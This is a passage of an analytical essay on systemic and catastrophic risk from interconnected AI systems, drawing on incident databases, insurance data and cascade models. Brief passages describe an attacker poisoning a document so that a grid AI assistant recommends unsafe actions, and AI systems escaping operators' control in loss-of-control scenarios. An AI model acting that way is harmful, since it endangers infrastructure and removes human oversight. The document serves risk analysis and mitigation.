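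The grades rank incidents but do not show how much worse one is than another, so nobody can fit a power law to them. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have grade 1 and 10 have grade 5. If the other 322 all have grades between 2 and 4, about one in 33 incidents at grade 2 or above has grade 5. Calculating a power-law exponent from that ratio would require knowing how many times larger the harm is at grade 5 than at grade 2.

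| Assumed loss at the start of grade 5, relative to grade 2 | Implied tail exponent α |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 1.5 |

The same counts therefore cannot show whether raising the cap would matter much for the average loss.

Giudici and his co-authors use measures that need only the order of the grades. They conclude that environmental and infrastructure harms deserve closer examination because these score highest on an index of concentration, though they caution that a high score does not mean greater severity. For large failures, the scores mean nearly the opposite, since the index is highest, at about 0.462, when every incident has the same grade. Infrastructure scores 0.459 because its direct grades lie almost entirely at the bottom of the scale. Hardly any incident in the tracker did serious damage to infrastructure.

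The grades are also uncertain. Language models assign them because the database has grown too large for people to grade. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts independently graded ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched this low level.

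To be useful for estimating tails, the tracker would need to record a quantity with a unit, such as dollars lost, people affected or systems stopped, and whether one incident caused another. A fault that hit fifty firms through one model might enter the database as one incident or as fifty, depending on how journalists reported it, and the two counts would give very different tails.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

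Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and AI researchers, think the frequency and severity of AI incidents are moving in opposite directions. One of the firms involved, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, built an index of incidents from incident databases, lawsuits and company disclosures, and compared it with an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. They consider the data too noisy, and the period covered too short, for strong conclusions.

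The size of the largest event depends more on the total number of incidents than on the rate per use. By Newman's rule for record events, four times as many incidents would make the largest about 6.5 times as big if α is 1.74, as in the cyber insurance data, or 16 times as big if α is 1.5, even if the upper limit stayed the same.

Trout and colleagues believe that the upper limit itself is rising, because firms use AI for more consequential work. They compare two cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to pay its customer less than 1,000 Canadian dollars. In 2025, Google faced a lawsuit over false claims by its AI search feature that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The second amount is more than ten thousand times the first, a far larger increase than four or even ten times as many incidents would produce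 by chance. But these cases were chosen as examples and are not the largest loss of each year, and the solar company's losses are only alleged.

In each example, one system harmed people who dealt with it directly, and no failure passed to another system. The losses grew because the decisions had become more valuable, just as data breaches grew when companies stored more records. Links between AI systems in different sectors played no part.

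Trout and colleagues worry about linked losses because firms depend on a small number of model providers, so a defect at one provider could affect thousands of insured firms at once. They think private insurers could cover part of such a loss if it were no more than about $50 billion, but almost none of a larger one. They estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies written for other risks, which makes it hard for an insurer to add up how much it would owe if one provider failed. One of their remedies is to exclude losses caused by a model provider's failure, which would protect insurers but leave the firms that rely on the provider to bear the loss.

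They also describe a scenario in which a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of US output over five years if insurers withdrew cover, firms stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers abandoned terrorism cover, and construction projects and airlines stalled until governments stepped in. In this scenario, the AI failure starts the cascade, which then spreads through contracts and loss of confidence. The total loss, at least twenty times the direct damage, is a worst case that assumes governments do not intervene quickly, although they did in 2001.

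### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has a record of interactions complete enough to fit a distribution, which the incident databases lack. Agents write posts, comment on them and reply to one another, as people do on Reddit. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents over eight months.

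For posts with at least 100 comments, a power law with an exponent of 2.22 fitted less well than a log-normal curve or a power law with an exponential cutoff and an exponent of about 2.1. For the launch phase alone, a pure power law with an exponent of about 2.0 was adequate. Human Reddit users produce heavier tails, with exponents between 1.7 and 1.9, so a higher cutoff would raise the average discussion size more among people than among these agents.

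The cutoff may have appeared because the population shrank. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell more than tenfold. The theory of finite systems predicts that a smaller population would limit discussions at a smaller size. But the agents, the site and the completeness of the data also changed over those months, and the study does not separate these effects. Fitting the cutoff month by month against the number of active agents would test this explanation more directly.

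Moltbook threads do not look like chains of failures near the critical point. In a critical branching process, a thread with ten times as many comments would be about three times as deep and three times as wide. On Moltbook, it is only about 1.3 times as deep but nearly 13 times as wide. Most threads of at least 25 comments are about three replies deep, and few exceed seven. Large discussions arise because many agents answer the same post, and seldom because replies lead to more replies. The post acts more like the shared source of an outage than the start of a cascade.

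This weakens a warning by De Marzo and colleagues, who argue from network theory that misinformation could reach the whole population through a few highly connected agents, however weakly it spreads. The theory they cite concerns very large networks with hubs, and they did not track any false claim from agent to agent. An agent might also comment on a post without believing it, or act on a post without commenting. The depth measurements exclude threads with 100 or more comments, which hold about 62 percent of all comments.

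They also affected the tail by removing 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These were 0.8 percent of posts but held about half of all stored comments. Removing them makes sense for a study of ordinary conversation, but the floods are among the events that matter most for estimating how large an event on the site can become. A fit that included them might put the cutoff much higher.

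The agents were also not fully independent of one another, because many shared an owner. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Agents with the same owner may have the same instructions and model, so one person's mistake could change the behaviour of dozens of them at once.

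## Arguments about civilization-scale failure

No failure of shared technology has ever threatened a whole civilization, so the claim that linking AI systems could cause such a failure rests on argument. The claim's plausibility depends partly on how large the failure would have to be.

### Measures of civilization-scale

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. It sets the lowest proposed threshold, separating minor cases from serious ones at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, the level at which US agencies treat an event as national. The CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies almost four times that much, and most people had forgotten it within weeks.

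Global thresholds are much higher. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, the global risk researchers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković would count 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) instead sets thresholds at the loss of a tenth and a quarter of the world's population. It uses a tenth because losses of that size have happened before and a quarter because losses that large have not, and it calls the choice partly arbitrary.

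| Measure | Threshold | Largest failures of shared technology so far |
|---|---|---|
| National event, used by Stix and colleagues | $1.4 billion | Several have exceeded it |
| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | The MyDoom worm cost about 1/140 of the money threshold |
| Global decimation, Kemp and colleagues | A tenth of humanity (about 830 million people) and severe disruption of critical systems | Nothing comparable |
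| Global catastrophe, Kemp and colleagues | A quarter of humanity (about 2.1 billion people) and the same disruption | Nothing comparable |

The money threshold is the easiest to reach. Ten trillion dollars is less than a tenth of the world's annual output, so a long worldwide recession could cost that much without endangering any society's survival. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also sets a threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, but it counts people affected, not killed. By that measure, a long outage across several large countries could qualify even if hardly anyone died.

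Other definitions depend on what a society can still do. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that the decline must persist. They set no numerical threshold, but say that any assessment must name the functions it covers, measure their loss and state what would count as recovery. Duration matters because a loss can be total but brief. In the Iberian blackout, Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply for less than a day.

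Henderson and colleagues value the largest event in their cyber-loss data at $2 billion at most, so a loss at the global threshold of $10 trillion would be 5,000 times as large. If their power law with α = 1.74 continued that far, such a loss would happen about once in 2,300 years, or about once in 300 years with α = 1.5. These rough estimates assume that there is no cutoff and that conditions stay as they were from 2020 to 2024. AI integration could make such losses more frequent by making the tail heavier, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

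### The case that integration brings such failures within reach

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three ways harm from AI could reach this scale. An AI system could do enormous damage directly, a common weakness could make many services fail together (common-mode failure), or a failure in one service could cause failures in others (propagation). They warn that simultaneous failures do not prove that one caused another. Common-mode failure happens when a shared dependency breaks, while propagation depends on the branching ratio.

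The argument about propagation starts from links that older studies of infrastructure left out. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency describe how a grid operator's AI assistant could spread a failure. An attacker corrupts a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine. A tired operator accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other automated tools reuse the same false information, which delays the repair. A failure can spread this way even between systems that no cable or pipe connects. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) likewise argue that AI can let local disruptions cascade between fields that were previously separate.

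The argument about common weaknesses rests on the small number of suppliers. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish the failure of one model that many organizations use from the correlated failure of several models with similar data or designs. A biased or faulty model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. They also criticize the EU's AI Act for presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A smaller model embedded in hospitals or power stations could do more damage than a larger one that few institutions rely on.

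Speed is the most distinctive part of the case for civilization-scale failure. Thapa and colleagues argue that failures which once took hours to spread between physical systems could spread between AI systems faster than operators can investigate. The effect of speed depends on the branching ratio, which is the average number of further failures each failure causes. Faster spread makes a cascade much larger when the ratio is above the critical value of 1, but has little effect when it is well below 1. For example, suppose the ratio is 1.5 and operators need half an hour to respond. If each failure takes ten minutes to cause the next ones, the cascade contains about 8 failures when operators act. If it takes one minute, the cascade contains about 575,000, provided the system has that many components. With a ratio of 0.9, the totals are about 3 and 10.

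Thapa and colleagues warn that AI systems meant to protect infrastructure could reinforce one another's reactions and make a disturbance worse. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe scenarios in which AI agents run an electricity grid and trading agents copy one another or develop private signals. They suggest that a single mistake in such a grid could cause a blackout large enough to halt a society. The scenarios show how this could happen but not how likely it is.

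The loss of fallbacks matters most for recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organization can still have the legal right and physical means to switch off an AI system but no workable way to operate without it. Switching it off also doesn't undo what people and other systems have already done based on its output. Recovery can then get stuck in a loop, for example when a communications failure slows the crews trying to repair it. A society might still have the engineers, equipment and knowledge it needs but be unable to bring them together.

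Stix and colleagues argue that competition will push societies towards this condition. As AI systems improve, firms and governments have growing reasons to give them more access and wider permissions in critical work. Society eventually reaches what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system pursuing the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the problem of AI systems' goals would not remove the danger.

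The case has little direct evidence. Each step in the argument has some support, but nobody has observed the whole chain of failures. Thapa and colleagues classified 23 sources as relevant to failures that spread between systems, compared with 65 on how attackers get into AI systems, and they describe the empirical evidence on failures spreading between systems as sparse. Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that a long chain of failures is a more likely route to catastrophe than direct harm.

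### The case that failures stop short

The best-documented failure that spread between firms is the NotPetya attack of 2017. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found in *Pirates without Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that the disruption spread from the firms hit by the attack to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. The customers' loss given in the title of MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* is more than the $13 billion that Johansmeyer's catalogue lists for the whole attack, so loss catalogues may leave out much of the damage that spreads.

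Each dollar of direct loss led to several dollars of loss elsewhere, which would support the case for alarm if losses had kept multiplying at that rate. They cannot have, because five further steps of fourfold growth from direct losses of just under $4 billion would have produced a loss of nearly $4 trillion, and nothing of the kind happened. The ratio must have fallen below 1 within a few steps.

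Crosignani and colleagues report that firms drew on cash reserves after the attack and borrowed from banks, mainly through existing credit lines. Customers with more alternative suppliers lost less. Affected customers were later more likely to find new suppliers and to drop the firms that the attack had hit. Firms that absorb losses or change suppliers pass on less of the damage, so a failure can weaken as it moves away from its source, even in a densely connected economy.

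People also cut connections on purpose. Henderson and colleagues report that as news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not yet reached began switching off their computers by hand. They see such responses as a reason to think their power law, which has no cutoff, is too pessimistic.

Epidemics provide the most systematic evidence. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* observes that infections seldom kept growing exponentially, probably because people changed their behaviour and governments imposed restrictions. Several models that assumed unchecked transmission greatly overestimated deaths, even within the first four weeks of a forecast. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* compared features of models that forecast US deaths and found that allowing for changes in behaviour improved accuracy the most. A forecast of AI cascades that used a fixed branching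 ratio might overestimate their size for the same reason.

Operators also learn from failures. After one failure, CrowdStrike changed how it releases updates, and losses from computer worms fell after 2004, if the early estimates are roughly right. Small failures among AI agents would also expose weak links, and firms would have strong financial reasons to repair them before a larger failure spread through them.

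Even a very large disaster might not end a civilization. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) expresses doubt that an event killing a tenth of humanity would permanently change its course. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that a collapse with no eventual recovery is extremely unlikely. People live in many places and depend on technology to different degrees, so a cascade through AI systems would need some further mechanism to reach everyone.

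### Where the two cases conflict

Both cases could be right about different kinds of failure. The companies that unplugged their computers during NotPetya knew an attack was under way, but firms might get no warning of a shared model's subtle mistakes. Customers who changed suppliers needed one that still worked, and they might not find one if every supplier used the same faulty model.

Human responses also take time. During COVID-19, people had days or weeks to react before each new round of infections. In the earlier example with a branching ratio of 1.5, a half-hour response was quick enough for a cascade with ten-minute steps but far too late for one with one-minute steps. The opposing case is therefore stronger for failures that pass through contracts, deliveries and staff than for those that pass directly between software agents.

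A hospital that switches off its computers to avoid infection loses the use of them just as an infected hospital does, although it can restart them sooner. If such shutdowns become widespread, they can stop a technical cascade but cause an economic one.

A gradual response may also fail to end a cascade. The epidemic research found that changes in behaviour tend to make growth more linear. If total infections rise at a steady rate, each infection is causing about one more, so the branching ratio is close to 1. People take precautions when danger rises and relax when it falls, much as load builds and drains in a sandpile. Firms might respond to AI failures in the same way, which would prevent explosive growth but keep the system close to the critical point, where large cascades remain possible.

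### Sudden changes of regime

Some researchers think the worst outcomes would differ in kind from everyday failures, rather than being rare, extreme versions of them. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system with one control variable, such as its computing resources or its freedom to act, which fluctuates at random. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss until the variable passes a critical value. The safe state then disappears, and the system jumps to a distant state where losses are large. Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the critical value.

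This conclusion requires the jump to be unlimited in size just past the critical value, and Perrier's own example does not meet that condition. The example uses the energy function x³ − ax, where x is the system's state and a is the control variable. The stable state is the local minimum of the energy, at x = √(a/3). It exists only when a is positive, and it grows smoothly from zero as a increases. Raising a past the threshold at a = 0 therefore causes a small shift instead of a jump, and there is no safe state below the threshold.

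If the loss is proportional to x, a loss ten times as large requires the control variable to go a hundred times as far past the threshold, so the tail is heavy only if the control variable varies extremely widely. Perrier assumes this variation but does not show it for any AI system.

The general idea does not depend on that example. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated interdependent networks that collapsed abruptly, and populations of AI agents tipped suddenly from little sharing to majority sharing. In such systems, a record of small failures is almost useless for predicting the size of a collapse, because small failures and collapses arise under different conditions.

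The cap on system size matters more if each collapse destroys a fixed share of everything connected than if losses follow a power law. If such collapses are equally frequent in small and large systems, a system a hundred times as large has an average loss a hundred times as large. On a power law with α = 1.5 that runs up to the cap, the average loss rises only tenfold. Merging sectors that can each collapse in this way is therefore worse than the usual tail calculation implies.

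Integration would matter less if the sudden change came from one highly capable system escaping its operators' control. Such a system might reach any computer on the internet, even if the firms that own the computers had not linked their AI systems. The damage would then depend on the system's abilities and the quality of defences. The number of links between ordinary AI services would mainly affect how quickly society could recover.

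### Slow accumulation

Other severe outcomes might happen without a cascade or any other large event. Grey and Segerie describe risks that build up gradually, such as people losing skills, a few organizations gaining power, and false content making it harder to establish facts. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the possibility that people delegate so many decisions that they permanently lose meaningful influence over their future. Each step along the way may look sensible to whoever takes it.

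Sienicki and Sienicki keep this possibility separate when they calculate the probability of a permanent loss. They multiply the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe by the chance that it leads to a permanent loss, then add the chance of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe. They don't estimate either part. Suppose, for example, that the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance and leads to a permanent loss once in 100 cases, so the first part is 1 in 100,000. If a gradual loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it contributes ten times as much, and reducing the size of cascades would remove less than a tenth of the total risk.

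A cap on the size of single events does not limit harm that accumulates without them. The total harm depends on how fast it builds up and whether anything reverses it. Linking AI systems can still make it build up faster, since every new link gives people another reason to leave a task to machines.

Accumulation can also make a later cascade worse. If a sector each year loses 5 percent of its remaining staff who can work without AI, about 36 percent of them are left after 20 years. The sector might have no serious incident in that time, but an outage at the end would disrupt far more work, and for longer, than the same outage at the beginning. Stix and colleagues describe a state of vulnerability that similarly combines gradual change with a sudden trigger.

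### What the proposed remedies would change

Most of the proposed remedies limit one route to a large failure and leave others open.

| Remedy | Branching ratio | Cap | Shared dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely coupled regions | Lower if they remove links that add failures | Lower, if the remaining links open in time | No change |
| A variety of models | Lower if different models catch one another's errors | No change | Weaker, if their faults are independent |
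| Circuit breakers | Lower once they trip | Lower only if they isolate part of the system | Weaker if they stop a faulty update early |
| Manual capacity | Lower | Lower, because some work can continue | Less harm when the shared system fails |
| Narrow permissions | Lower | Lower if some actions become impossible | No change, but less harm from each agent |

Loosely coupled regions would limit cascades that spread from place to place, but they would have less spare capacity to share. The simulated grids did best at an intermediate size. A regional boundary would pass tests that start one failure in one region, which could give false reassurance about a fault in a model that every region runs.

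Using a variety of models addresses that weakness, but there is evidence that models make similar mistakes, so the benefit is uncertain. Regulators could ask firms to test whether their main and backup models fail on the same cases. This would measure the protection directly, unlike counting suppliers.

Circuit breakers stop an activity automatically when it crosses a set limit. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such limits can work before anyone understands the problem, which makes them one of the few remedies fast enough for software cascades. A breaker that only slows the spread has to trip very early. If a breaker cuts the branching ratio from 1.5 to 0.8 after five generations of failures, the cascade averages about 51 failures in total. If it trips after ten generations, the total is about 400, and more than half of those failures happen after it trips.

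A breaker can also cause harm. In Spain, equipment that disconnected generators to protect them made the voltage rise further, while equipment that cut the lines to France protected the rest of Europe. The effect depended on whether the disconnected part had been helping to stabilize the system. Breakers between AI systems would need to be checked for this and tested under heavy load, because a payment network that stops accepting transactions can spread a failure as well as contain one.

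Keeping the capacity to work without AI affects more routes to large-scale failure than any other measure. If a quarter of the organizations that would otherwise fail can carry on by hand, a branching ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.9, which takes the system from supercritical to subcritical. The same preparation cuts the number of failures from a shared fault by a quarter, makes it easier to switch a system off, speeds recovery and slows the loss of skills. But staff must practise, and the fallback must not depend on the same network, supplier or data as the system it replaces, which rules out a second copy of the same AI service.

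Narrow permissions reduce both the direct harm an AI system can do and the spread of failures. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has limited access, isolated connections, a way to reverse its actions, and human approval for important steps. Stix and colleagues recommend that organizations ask whether a system needs each ability, grant only the permissions its task requires, and prepare emergency plans. Human approval is least effective when decisions are fast and the system's recommendations are usually right, because people then tend to accept them without checking.

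Rules that single out models by training compute don't directly affect any of the quantities in the table. They may identify the developers whose models could do the most direct harm, but they miss smaller systems whose failure would stop essential work. The criteria that Hacker and colleagues propose come closer. They cover how widely harm could extend, whether it would damage institutions as well as individuals, whether it could be irreversible, and how far connections could spread it.

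The remedies also cost money every year, while the failures they prevent may be decades apart. A firm that keeps trained staff and a second supplier has higher costs than a competitor without them, and most of the benefit goes to other firms in the network. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a general problem of competition, in which choices that are reasonable for each firm can leave everyone less safe. Firms may therefore give up manual capacity soonest where AI works best, unless customers, insurers or regulators make them keep it.
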